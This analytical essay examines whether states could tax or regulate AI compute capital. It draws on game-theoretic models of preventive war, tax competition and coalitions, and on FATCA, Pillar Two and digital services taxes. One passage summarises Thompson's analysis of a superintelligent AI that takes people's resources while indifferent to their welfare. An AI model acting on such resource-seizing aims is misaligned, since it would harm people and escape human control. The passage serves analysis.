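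A crude way to apply this to compute capital is to assume that a state's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the world's capital. Suppose a defector starts with 10 percent and attracts all new investment. With 5 percent growth and no depreciation, its share rises by 4 points in the first year. With 30 percent depreciation, it rises by 27 points, and with 100 percent growth as well, by 65 points. In the first case, the states can make a new bargain every year without either wanting to fight. In the other two, the shift exceeds 25 points, and the defector cannot credibly promise enough to prevent a conflict.

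The same reasoning applies to exclusion, which is a less destructive way than war to stop a rival's growth. If exclusion destroyed only 5 percent of what was at stake and worked as well as a war, a shift of just over 5 percentage points would make it worthwhile. Past sanctions have rarely been that effective, so the real threshold is probably higher.

The declining state has a commitment problem too. As Fearon points out, if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept its rival's new demands, it would not need to fight now. Likewise, excluders could wait if they could bind themselves to punish even a much stronger defector. This is why Trammell and Patel place some hope in AI that makes commitments binding.

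### When early action deters and when it leads to conflict

A state may decide not to rise if it can see that doing so would provoke early punishment. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than unplanned economic growth. In its model, the threat of preventive war deters this investment if the other side can observe it perfectly. But if a state can invest in secret, it may present its rivals with the result, and rivals who suspect this may attack without proof. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Iran, which has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful and would do so whether or not that was true.

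A tax haven is easier to observe than a weapons programme because it has to advertise its low rate to attract investors, and large data centres are hard to hide. However, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellite images can reveal how much computing a country has, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable its AI is. This limit matters more for a regime of safety rules than for a tax on the machines.

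Deterrence also requires states to be willing to exclude a haven early, when they have the least reason to. A haven with 2 percent of the world's capital costs them little revenue, so each can easily leave enforcement to the others. By the time the losses are large enough to unite them, exclusion may no longer be cheap or effective. They may also be unsure how much the haven will grow. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that models of shifting power predict too much war because they assume that states can foresee the shift. States that have to estimate it from past and present strength fight less often. The same uncertainty might lead states to wait for better evidence about a haven until it was too late to act.

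If exclusion fails because too many states keep trading, the state that feels most threatened might consider force, which needs fewer partners than an embargo. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that it could be rational for a country to attack before a rival builds AI far beyond human ability, because the rival could then ignore every treaty it had signed. Lost tax revenue is a much weaker motive, at least until the defector's growth becomes a military threat. Attacking a haven would also destroy machines owned largely by the excluding states' own investors. Attacking the United States or another nuclear power would risk nuclear retaliation, which could do far more damage than any tax revenue could offset.

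Milder pressure may be safer and more useful. *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that limited containment can make a rising state's cooperation more believable, because a state with hostile aims then gains less by pretending to be friendly. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, show that sanctions can prevent a war by slowing a shift in power, even if they never change the target's policy. In the example with 5 percent growth and 30 percent depreciation, if exclusion halved the defector's share of new investment, its share of world capital would rise by 12 points in the first year instead of 27. That is well below the 25-point rise at which war becomes worthwhile in Powell's model. According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, however, McCormack and Pascoe also found that sanctions that are too weak or too destructive can make war more likely.

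## Whether concentration in one country can last

If the excluders act too late, one defector may end up hosting most of the world's compute capital. That outcome is a concentration equilibrium if no state or investor can then gain by changing course. Five changes could break it up:

- A rival state undercuts the host's tax.
- Investors leave because they no longer trust the host.
- The host raises its tax or seizes the machines, and new investment stops.
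- The other states regroup against the host.
- The host splits, if it is a bloc of several states.

### A low tax is easy to copy

A host that attracted its capital with a low tax can lose it to any state with a lower tax, and the loss is quick because the machines are short-lived. Suppose a haven hosts 80 percent of the world's capital and a second haven then attracts all new investment. If world capital grows at 5 percent a year and depreciates at 30 percent, the earlier formula for new investment implies that the first haven's share falls to 40 percent in two years. If world capital instead grows at 100 percent a year, the same fall takes about six months.

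The first haven could match the offer but would collect less revenue. If competition drove taxes to zero, as in the extreme case described earlier, it would earn little beyond payments for its land and electricity.

The possibility that capital will move to a second haven weakens Trammell and Patel's argument. A haven has to stay large for some time before it has the economic or military strength to threaten the excluders, and one that might lose half its share of the capital within two years may never become that strong. The move would not restore the regime, though, because the excluders can't tax capital in the second haven either.

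### Agglomeration rents

Capital is harder to lure away if it earns more in the host country before tax. If machines yield 12 percent a year in the country that already has most of them and 10 percent elsewhere, the extra two points are an agglomeration rent. The host can tax up to two points more than any other state and still keep the capital. On $1 trillion of machines, that is up to $20 billion a year, even if every other state does not tax capital at all.

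Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, work out how high the tax can go when a rival responds. Their model has two countries with equal numbers of workers, and firms that can move. Shipping costs money, so firms want to be near their customers and people live more cheaply near the firms. Once shipping is cheap enough, all industry gathers in one country. If taxes take a fraction *t* of income there and *t*\* in the other country, a firm stays as long as

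(1 − *t*)Ω ≥ 1 − *t*\*

where Ω is the firm's real income before tax in the host country, divided by what it would earn if it moved alone. In the example, Ω is 12/10, or 1.2. If the rival charges nothing, the host can take a sixth of the return, which is the same two points out of 12.

The rival may choose not to undercut the host, because its lower rate would also apply to everything it already taxes. Suppose it collects $10 billion a year from a 5 percent tax on $200 billion of machines that serve local customers. To win a $1 trillion cluster, it would have to charge two points less than the host on all $1.2 trillion. It would gain revenue only if its new rate were above 0.83 percent, so the host can charge 2.83 percent without being undercut. Baldwin and Krugman compare the host to a monopolist that sets its price just low enough to keep competitors out. If the rival can offer newcomers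 a special rate, as India has done for foreign cloud companies, the host's margin falls back to two points.

A host in this position has a reason to support a minimum tax. The rival already charges 5 percent, so it would lose nothing if every state agreed to charge at least that much, but it could no longer threaten to undercut the host. The host could then raise its tax to 7 percent and collect $70 billion a year instead of $28 billion. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, too, a floor just below the lowest existing rate helps the host and leaves the other country no worse off, while a single common rate always harms at least one of them. So a defector that has won the capital might later want part of the regime it refused to join.

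They also report that from 1965 to 2000, corporate tax revenue was always a larger share of output in Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries than in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. The gap widened until the mid-1980s, then narrowed, mostly because the share rose in the poorer countries. This does not look like a race to the bottom, but the measure is crude because revenue also rises when companies make more profit.

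The rent from clustering protects a host country only against firms leaving one at a time. If the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute all moved to the same country, they would keep most of that rent, so a small difference in tax might be enough to make them move. The former host would have to set its tax two points below the new host's to get them back, which is why Baldwin and Krugman warn that the loss may be irreversible.

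### Whether compute clusters earn such rents

In Baldwin and Krugman's model, the rent is largest when shipping costs are moderate. If nothing can cross borders, firms can't serve both countries from one place. If shipping is free, location doesn't matter and the rent is zero. Computing services are nearly free to ship. A signal in optical fibre crosses the Atlantic in about 30 milliseconds, while a chatbot often takes seconds to write an answer, so a data centre can serve customers in almost any country.

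The remaining advantages are in building and running the machines. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so operators put them on one campus or on a few campuses with fast links between them. This gives an owner a reason to add chips to an existing campus, but the next campus doesn't have to be in the same country. Electricity mostly works against concentration. An existing grid connection is a reason to install replacement chips at the same site, but each new data centre lengthens the queue for connections, so the next one may open sooner abroad.

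Skilled staff are a more promising source of rent. Engineers, builders and specialist suppliers gather where companies build data centres, which makes the next one cheaper or faster to build there. But automation would erode this advantage. Robot factories might still earn a rent after that, because they save on shipping if their suppliers are nearby. The rent from location could therefore be small for data centres and larger once compute capital includes robot factories.

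In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger thezvi thinks network effects keep technology companies in California despite their frequent threats to leave. The post's rule of thumb is that most people tolerate high taxes on income and realised gains if a place offers them enough, but leave with their capital if it taxes their wealth. The post is about people and companies and offers little data, but an annual tax on the value of machines is closer to a wealth tax than to an income tax.

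### The temptation to tax what cannot leave

A company can bargain hard before it builds, because it can still go elsewhere. After it builds, the host country can change the terms. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), with mines and oil fields as the main examples. Chips are easier to remove than a mine, but a host could forbid their export.

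*Competition for FDI with Vintage Investment and Agglomeration Advantages* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2008) shows how this temptation can end a country's lead. In its model, two countries compete for one new foreign direct investment (FDI) in each period. An investment lasts two periods and cannot move, and a country has to tax old and new investments at the same rate. One country therefore always has an old investment to tax, while its rival has none and so loses no existing revenue by offering a lower rate.

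Suppose each investment can pay at most $100 million a year. The host can charge the maximum and collect $100 million from the old investment even if it loses the new one. If the rival offers a tax of $45 million, the host would have to charge both investments $45 million to keep up, and would collect only $90 million. It therefore does better to charge the maximum and lose the new investment. (This ignores the future value of winning, which leads both countries to charge less.) Either country would lose out if its tax were predictable, so both vary their taxes at random. If location gives no cost advantage, the host wins the new investment only one time in four.

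Konrad and Kovenock find that an agglomeration advantage improves the host country's chances of winning new investment, but the host is still more likely to lose it than to win it. The advantage also lowers both countries' taxes on average because it makes the contest more even. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, by contrast, the host keeps its cluster indefinitely. The results differ because Konrad and Kovenock's host can exploit old investment, which cannot move. If countries can offer incentives to new investors alone, the host's lead becomes more stable, although its revenue may fall.

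Fast growth also reduces the host's temptation to tax existing machines heavily and forgo new investment. With 5 percent growth and 30 percent depreciation, last year's machines make up about 70 percent of this year's total. A host that considers only this year's revenue will forgo new investment if attracting it requires a tax below 70 percent of the maximum. If the total grows 3.3-fold a year, as AI compute has recently, the old machines make up only 22 percent, and the host will cut its tax much further to attract new ones. Concentration is therefore more stable during a boom than when growth slows.

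A host could also seize the machines. Suppose a haven collects $20 billion a year from $1 trillion of foreign-owned machines. If it seized them, they would be worth $500 billion to it, because it would lose software updates and many customers. Nobody would invest there again. Under the earlier condition for keeping an agreement, the haven leaves the machines alone only if its discount factor δ is at least (500 − 20)/500, or 0.96. If it collected $40 billion a year, 0.92 would be enough. So the haven with the lowest tax gives up the least revenue by seizing the machines it hosts.

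If the haven expects its tax revenue to grow by 5 percent a year, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.91. But the lower threshold depends on investors bringing the new machines, so it doesn't apply to factories that can reproduce themselves.

Investors who foresee a risk of seizure will want a higher return. A 2 percent yearly risk of losing everything roughly cancels two percentage points of extra annual return from agglomeration. The risk probably rises as more capital gathers in one country, because there is more to seize and the host has less to fear from the owners' home states. Some investors would therefore go elsewhere before all the capital had moved to the host, even if the host had the lowest tax.

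The United States is in a stronger position than a haven because most of the owners are American companies, which can defend their property in American courts and through American politics. The government could also forbid them to build abroad, an order a haven can't give to foreign companies. *Dos Capital* notes that major powers can use capital controls of this kind.

### Spare capacity as protection

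A company can protect itself from heavy taxes in its host country by building enough capacity in another country to move production there. *Tax Competition When Governments Lack Commitment* (Janeba 2000) models a company that builds in two countries before either government sets its tax. *Government Collusion in Janeba's Model of Multijurisdictional Tax Competition* (Barton) explains and extends this model.

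Suppose a company operates in two countries and can earn $10 billion by serving all its customers. If it can serve up to 80 percent of them from either country alone, each government can count on taxing only the 20 percent that the other country can't serve. Each then collects $2 billion on average, and the company keeps $6 billion, less the cost of its extra capacity. If it can serve everyone from either country alone, competition drives both taxes to zero. If it has no spare capacity and splits what it has evenly between the two countries, each government can take everything the company earns from its half.

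Computing suits this strategy because an operator can move many jobs between data centres without shipping anything. But idle chips are expensive when they lose 30 percent of their value a year, so companies will probably spread the capacity they use across countries and keep only a little spare. That limits what they lose if one country seizes their machines, but gives them less protection against taxes.

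The governments can also cooperate. In Barton's extension, when the company has full capacity in each of two countries, the countries can agree to tax everything and get $5 billion a year each. A country that undercuts gets $10 billion once and nothing afterwards, so the agreement holds if the discount factor δ is at least one half. If the company has less capacity, the countries can take turns setting the slightly lower tax, which works if δ is at least 0.62. Investors who spread their machines to escape one host may therefore create two or three hosts that can form a small regime.

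### When the other states regroup

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study when a group can safely exclude others. Each player in their model has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total can exclude everyone else and divide the gains, but its members can't make a binding promise not to exclude one another later. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to exclude the rest.

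If three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them have more than half of the total and can exclude the third. But if the players with 3 and 4 exclude the strongest, the player with 4 has more than half of the remaining 7 and can exclude the player with 3. The weaker member of any pair faces the same danger and therefore refuses to help exclude the third player, so all three stay.

If three players have powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest has more power than the other two combined and can exclude them both. It needs no partner to do this, so the fear of betrayal no longer protects the other two.

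In the model, weaker players can also succeed in excluding a stronger one. Suppose a player with a power of 10 joins the group of 3, 4 and 5. It has 45 percent of the total, but the other three have 12 between them and can exclude it. They can trust one another enough to do so because their own coalition is self-enforcing. None of them would rather join the strong player, since it would have more than half of the power in any smaller group that included it. But if its power grows from 10 to 13, it can exclude all three.

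For AI capital, this means the excluders can regroup against a host larger than any one of them, but only while it is weaker than all of them combined. The model leaves out the trade that excluders lose by shutting the host out, which gives each of them a reason to keep trading with it. The model also holds power fixed, but a partner with a power of 5 is less safe to ally with if it may have 8 next year. Members that expect this growth may turn on the partner first, as in the earlier models of preventive action.

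States can also form a group by agreeing on a common tax, without excluding anyone. Agrawal finds that a common tax among some states raises more total revenue than a minimum tax that covers all states. But without side payments, two states of different sizes form such a coalition only if they are similar enough.

In the earlier example with two large states and a small one, the large states each charge 11.6 percent when they compete. If they instead set a common rate to maximise their joint revenue, they charge 19.3 percent, and the small state raises its own rate from 6.8 to 10.7 percent. Each large state's revenue rises from $13.5 billion to $18.7 billion. The small state's revenue rises proportionally more, from $4.6 billion to $11.4 billion, and it hosts $107 billion of machines instead of $68 billion. A common tax can therefore benefit the states that adopt it and still increase the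 concentration of capital outside their group.

### Why a winning bloc might split

If the host is a bloc of states, some of its members can later exclude the rest, just as the bloc excluded outsiders. Tom Davidson raises this objection to his own argument in Forethought's article on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody form the first bloc.

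Acemoglu and colleagues' model suggests that the process would stop early. Suppose the 100 people have nearly but not exactly equal power. A pair is not self-enforcing, because the slightly stronger member can exclude the other, but a group of three is. Groups of four, five or six are not, because three of their members can exclude the rest. A group of seven is self-enforcing, because three members are too few to exclude the other four. By the same reasoning, groups of 15, 31 and 63 are self-enforcing.

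A bloc of 51 would therefore shrink to 31, and the 20 members who might be dropped have a reason not to join. But a bloc of 63 could exclude the other 37 and stay together, because 31 is less than half of 63. In this case, fear of a precedent makes the winning group larger but does not prevent the exclusion.

Real states are far from equal. The United States would account for nearly half of a bloc with its main allies. If it then grew slightly faster than they did, it could become larger than all of them combined, so they might hesitate to help it outgrow everyone else.

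Davidson gives four reasons why this might not stop a bloc:

- Its members may accept the risk, as people who stage coups do.
- A shared ideology such as democracy may hold them together.
- AI may let them make binding promises not to split.
- The winner may be a single country whose government can stop any part of it from breaking away.

He finds the reasons about ideology and government most convincing. The argument about government is stronger because it rests on powers that states already have. Those powers make a single large country a more durable host for AI capital than an alliance. Shared ideology is less dependable when a country could gain a lot by dropping an ally, and countries that all believe in democracy can still disagree about taxes.

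Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), who study deals between rulers and challengers in authoritarian regimes, argue that a deal shares power only if it redistributes power so that the ruler would lose by breaking it. A bloc could make its members' promises binding in the same way, by leaving each member in control of an input that the others need. The Netherlands, for example, would be safer as an ally if its partners did not build their own lithography machines. But losing a member would then slow the bloc down.

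### A host too strong to punish

If the host survives this, the other states may have to live with a power they cannot punish. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) analyses a more extreme case, in which a superintelligent AI wants people's resources and cares nothing for their welfare. Thompson argues that the AI might still restrain itself.

If people can move to a rival AI's territory, many will leave when the local AI steals everything, so it will have less to take later. If they are trapped, they will produce less when they expect to lose everything. In both cases, the earlier condition for keeping an agreement determines the AI's choice. For example, if taking everything yields 10 this year and 2 in each later year, while taking only part yields 6 every year, the AI takes only part if its discount factor δ is at least one half.

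In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays in advance, because it can't steal what they have not yet made. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI cares little about the future.

Investors can put their next machines elsewhere, so a patient host has a reason to keep its taxes moderate and leave their property alone. This argument applies less well to the excluders, because a country can't move away from a stronger neighbour, though it may be able to buy its computing from another supplier if one exists.

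Thompson also relies on comparative advantage, the argument that even an AI better than people at everything would leave some work to them because its time is worth more in other uses. But if more machines can be built cheaply, a host country may prefer to build another machine. The other states would then have little to offer except land, minerals and energy, which a much stronger state could take without their cooperation.

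Governments may also be less patient than a superintelligent AI. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. A government may lose the next election or fear a coup, and a leader who expects to be out of office in two years has less reason to protect revenue over the next twenty years.

Restraint would not restore the regime anyway. Even when exit or patience restrains Thompson's AI, the AI takes part of what people produce and decides how much. States that make something the host cannot yet make for itself would do better. A host could invade the Netherlands and seize its existing lithography machines, but it would still need the engineers' cooperation to get next year's machines.

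## Tax enforcement by exclusion, from bank secrecy to the global minimum tax

Governments already enforce some tax rules by excluding those who don't comply, or threatening to, and the United States has both used this method and been a target of it. It has threatened to penalise foreign banks that invest in America, and it has stayed outside agreements that most other rich countries joined. The outcome of each dispute depended largely on which side could better withstand a break in economic ties.

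### The American law on foreign bank accounts

For decades an American could hide money in a Swiss account with little risk, because Swiss law made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' names. In 2009 the American government discovered 52,000 undeclared American accounts at the Swiss bank UBS, worth $14.8 billion, according to *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)*, a brief from the American think tank ITEP. UBS paid $780 million that year to avoid prosecution. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues found in *Taxing Hidden Wealth* that American enforcement from 2008 onwards led about 50,000 people to disclose foreign accounts worth about $100 billion.

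But prosecutors can only pursue banks they already suspect. In March 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which covers nearly every bank and investment fund in the world. A foreign bank must report its American clients' accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If it does not, whoever pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30 percent of the payment. *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023) lists a bank's four choices: report its American clients, stop serving them, stop investing in the United States, or accept the loss of the 30 percent.

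Suppose a bank receives $400 million a year from American securities and pays $350 million a year to finance them. Its American clients bring in another $20 million a year, and reporting on them would cost $10 million. If the bank sold the securities and invested the money elsewhere, its profit on that money would fall from $50 million to $25 million.

| The bank's choice | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
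| Report its American clients | $60 million |
| Stop serving American clients | $50 million |
| Stop investing in the United States | $45 million |
| Accept the 30 percent loss | −$50 million |

The last choice is ruinous because the 30 percent applies to the whole payment rather than to the bank's profit, so it takes $120 million from a business that earns $50 million. The bank's best choice is to report, but if its American clients brought in less than $10 million a year, it would do better to drop them.

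Banks that comply must also withhold money from banks that do not, so each bank that joined made it more expensive for the rest to stay out. Each new member has much the same effect in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's climate club. The United States could also impose the penalty without a coalition, so no partner could weaken it by continuing to trade, as Argentina did during the grain embargo.

Bank secrecy laws obstructed reporting in many countries, and governments had to allow it to protect their own banks. By 2023, 114 countries had signed agreements with the United States. In 100 of them, banks report to their own government, which passes the data to the IRS. Switzerland signed in early 2013 and chose a different model, in which the government directs its banks to report to the IRS themselves. Johannesen and colleagues list 27 tax havens, 22 of which signed.

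If all other countries had refused together, they would have been the larger side, but each bank and each government decided separately. A Swiss bank that lost its American income would have struggled to compete with banks that kept theirs, while the United States could easily do without any one Swiss bank. American securities also work somewhat like a chokepoint, because no other country offers investors a market of the same size. If foreign banks had sold those securities all at once, American borrowers would have had to pay more for credit, but the American threat worked so well that the size of this increase was never tested.

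### What the banks reported

By 2018, about 45,000 institutions in 190 countries were reporting on 4.6 million accounts that held about $4 trillion, nearly half of it in tax havens. Johannesen and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of Americans in the top 0.01 percent by income owned foreign accounts, directly or through partnerships.

Many of the reports were incomplete. The researchers could not link 38 percent of the wealth to its owner's tax return, most often because the bank had left out the taxpayer's identification number. About 45 percent of accounts had no income figure. Nearly all the missing identification numbers came from countries where banks report through their own government, and the IRS had said it would not treat such gaps as serious violations until 2020. A government can therefore give in to a threat of exclusion and still comply poorly.

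The effect on tax evasion is harder to measure than the number of reports. One sign of evasion is "round-tripping", in which Americans send money to a haven and invest it back in the United States as if they were foreigners. Lisa De Simone and two colleagues found that investment from havens into American securities fell by 21 percent, or $15.3 billion, between 2012 and 2015, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business. Other research found that some evaders moved their money into property and art, which banks do not report.

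Americans' wealth in tax havens equalled about 10 percent of American output in 2018, compared with an estimate of about 7 percent for 2007. The share may have grown despite FATCA, or earlier researchers may have missed some of the wealth. Johannesen and colleagues consider FATCA's overall effect on compliance highly uncertain. The law is strong evidence that a large state can make foreign banks hand over information, but much weaker evidence that the information helps the state collect the tax it is owed.

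### The country outside the account-data standard

Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates much of international tax policy, approved the Common Reporting Standard, which was based on FATCA. Each participating country collects data on accounts that foreign residents hold in its banks and sends the data to their home countries every year.

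Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023), in *Automatic for the (tax) people*, used confidential banking statistics from 2014 to 2019 to measure what happened when countries signed up to automatic information sharing. Households' deposits in haven banks fell by 28.5 percent. Total deposits by non-bank customers fell by only 12.5 percent, because companies and investment funds hardly reacted. The effect lasted, unlike that of earlier treaties, which required a government to ask about a particular taxpayer.

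The study also found that some households moved their deposits to havens that had not joined. Deposits that non-bank financial firms in one haven held in another also grew, which suggests that some owners were hiding behind longer chains of shell companies.

By 2022, 119 jurisdictions had committed to some form of automatic exchange. The United States has never joined the common standard. In its FATCA agreements, it promises partner countries some data in return, but it sends them less than it receives. It therefore collects detailed information on Americans' accounts abroad while offering foreigners more secrecy than most of its partners do.

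The evidence that hidden money moved to the United States is suggestive at best. Exploratory analyses in De Simone and Stomberg's *Has FATCA succeeded in reducing tax evasion through foreign accounts?* (2023) suggest that foreign investors use the United States as a tax haven. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, ranked the United States above the Cayman Islands for financial secrecy, according to the law firm Wood LLP. But the ranking combines a secrecy score with a weight for the country's share of cross-border financial services, so a large financial centre can rank high without having attracted much hidden money. A rise in foreign deposits would not prove evasion either, because foreigners have many other reasons to keep money in the United States, such as the size of its markets and the safety of its banks.

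Other countries have done little to punish the United States for refusing to adopt the common standard, which has no equivalent of the 30 percent withholding. The European Union keeps a blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions and has listed Guam, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands, partly because they do not exchange account data automatically. But it has never listed the United States itself, which does not apply the standard either.

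The most likely explanation is that each country would lose more from a financial dispute than from the secrecy. If a country's residents hid $20 billion in American accounts, earned 5 percent a year on it and avoided a 30 percent tax, their government would lose $300 million a year. If a dispute with Washington raised the cost of borrowing by a tenth of a percentage point on $1 trillion of the country's debts, its borrowers would pay $1 billion more a year. These figures are invented, but the conclusion would hold for most countries even if they were far off, because those countries' banks need access to American markets much more than the United States needs any one of them.

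### How the global minimum tax works

The global minimum tax applies to company profits rather than individuals' accounts. In 2021 more than 135 states agreed that multinational companies with yearly revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. Officials call the agreement Pillar Two. *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Package* (Odintz, Granwell and colleagues, 2026) describes three rules that apply in a fixed order.

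Suppose a German company earns $100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 5 percent. It pays $5 million there, $10 million less than it would owe at the global minimum rate of 15 percent.

1. The haven can collect the missing $10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the haven does not, Germany collects it from the parent company under the income inclusion rule.
3. If Germany does not either, other states where the company operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. They divide it according to how many of the company's workers and how much of its equipment each of them has.

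(The actual calculation first exempts part of the profit from physical equipment and wages.)

The company pays $15 million in every case, so a haven that refuses to collect the top-up attracts no extra business and loses $10 million to other governments. In the payoff table for tax competition, the rules reduce *t*, the gain from undercutting a partner, without interrupting trade.

Havens have responded much as this reasoning predicts. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large revenue gains. Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. Multinationals had less reason to leave because another haven's low rate would no longer save them much.

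The undertaxed profits rule was supposed to make the agreement work even if a large country stayed out. Without it, a company based in that country would escape the top-up tax on profits in any haven that chose not to collect it. The rule also applies to profits in the company's home country. If an American company paid only 12 percent in the United States because of research credits, other countries that applied the rule could collect the remaining 3 percent.

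### The American rejection and the exemption

Republicans in Congress objected to letting foreign governments tax profits that American companies earned in the United States. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump issued an order rejecting the global minimum tax agreement.

The United States was outside the regime, and Congress then considered a penalty of its own against the regime's members. The proposed Section 899 of the tax code would have raised American taxes on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies. In the version the House passed, the extra tax rose by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points.

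The undertaxed profits rule gave each member little revenue compared with what American retaliation could cost its investors. Suppose American companies owed $1 billion under the rule and 20 states shared it equally, so that each collected $50 million. Suppose also that each state's investors earned $10 billion a year in the United States. An extra American tax of 5 percent on those earnings would cost them $500 million, ten times what their government had gained. A state could avoid that tax by leaving collection to the other 19, and the same incentive weakens sanctions coalitions.

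Section 899 would have hurt the United States too, by making it more expensive to borrow from abroad. Neither side carried out its threat. In late June 2025 the Treasury asked Congress to drop Section 899 because it had reached an understanding with the other G7 countries. In a statement on 28 June, the G7 supported exempting American companies from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule.

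On 5 January 2026 the OECD published the detailed terms, which 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed to. To be exempt, a company must have its parent in a country with a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent and a minimum tax of at least 15 percent on the profits companies report in their accounts. The country must also tax its companies' foreign income, and there must be no material risk that their foreign profits as a whole are taxed at less than 15 percent. So far only the United States qualifies. Other countries can ask for an assessment in 2027 or 2028.

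American companies still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that levy them. The exemption covers financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, and the countries that agreed to it will review its effects by 2029. The British government endorsed the deal two days after the announcement and promised to write it into law, according to the tax news service RegFollower. Section 899 has not come back, though Odintz and colleagues warn that it could if other countries fail to apply the exemption.

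### Retreat or accommodation

Critics regard the exemption as a concession to a stronger state. Milin and Georges point out in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that its conditions match existing American law almost exactly, so the United States didn't have to change anything to qualify. They also doubt that American law is equivalent to the global minimum tax, because the United States taxes its companies' foreign income at a minimum of 12.6 to 14 percent and pools the income from all foreign countries before checking whether companies have paid that minimum.

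Milin and Georges illustrate pooling with a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. A pooled minimum of 15 percent on $200 comes to $30, so the company owes another $10. The global rules apply the minimum to each country separately, so the company owes another $15 on the untaxed $100. An American company, whose minimum is pooled, therefore saves money by keeping some profit in a haven.

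Others read the deal as an accommodation between comparable taxes. The United States has had a minimum tax on foreign profits since 2017, before any other country, and its ordinary corporate rate is 21 percent. The deal also left the domestic top-up taxes in place. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, published in September 2026, observes that the agreement has survived despite predictions that it would collapse, and that several countries have since implemented it. Even Milin and Georges prefer the compromise to the end of the minimum tax or a trade war over it.

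Both readings fit part of what happened. The other countries gave up two rules that would have let them tax American companies' profits in third countries, one of which would also have reached profits in the United States. This looks like a retreat, because it followed Washington's threats against their investors and benefited only the United States. But they kept the right to tax what American companies earn within their own borders, a right the United States had never seriously contested.

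The money at stake is uncertain. Before any country applied the global minimum tax, the OECD expected it to raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year worldwide. Its July 2026 estimate, which allows for the American exemption, is $91 billion to $155 billion, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The exemption explains only part of the difference, because the OECD also used newer data and a more realistic list of participating countries. A Reuters report by Leigh Thomas gives an OECD estimate of $90 billion to $124 billion for 2024, before the exemption.

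That first-year figure equals 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* compares it with an early forecast of 6.5 to 8.1 percent. Cato opposes the tax and considers its costs strikingly large for the revenue it raises. It attributes the shortfall partly to models that assumed nearly every country would take part, when only about 55 had started. A minimum tax can evidently survive with partial membership, but it raises less revenue.

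The exemption could also weaken the domestic top-up taxes it left in place. Havens introduced them largely because another government would otherwise collect the money. That is no longer true of American companies' profits, except to the extent that the United States taxes them itself. Sarson notes in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* that a haven cannot offer a lower top-up rate to American companies alone, but it could abolish the tax for everyone. A haven that hosts mostly American companies would have the most to gain, while one with many European companies would lose revenue to those companies' home governments.

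### Digital services taxes and tariffs

Some governments also charge digital companies a digital services tax on their sales to local users. The tax applies to revenue rather than profit, and companies owe it even if they have no office in the country. Since 2020, Britain has taxed the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces at 2 percent. Most of the companies that pay such taxes are American, and American politicians of both parties consider them discriminatory.

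On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports that about half of the OECD's European members had proposed, announced or introduced such a tax. A month earlier the European Union had completed a deal that capped most American tariffs on its goods at 15 percent, but the deal did not settle the dispute over digital taxes (Binkley 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*).

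Canada had already given way to similar pressure. In June 2025, it was about to collect the first payments from a 3 percent tax when Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada withdrew the tax two days later. Britain still had its tax a year after that. Canada's goods exports to the United States equal nearly a fifth of its output, while Britain's equal about 2 percent. This difference is probably not the whole explanation, since the two governments were also negotiating over different things, but it is consistent with the country with less to lose holding out longer.

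American courts and procedures limit how quickly a president can carry out such a threat. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Within hours he replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under another law, which allows it for only 150 days (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 permits longer-lasting tariffs but requires an investigation first. In a wider trade dispute with Brazil, the American government opened such an investigation in July 2025 and announced a 25 percent tariff a year later. A country that expects a year's delay might keep its digital tax and hope to bargain, unless uncertainty over trade costs it too much in the meantime.

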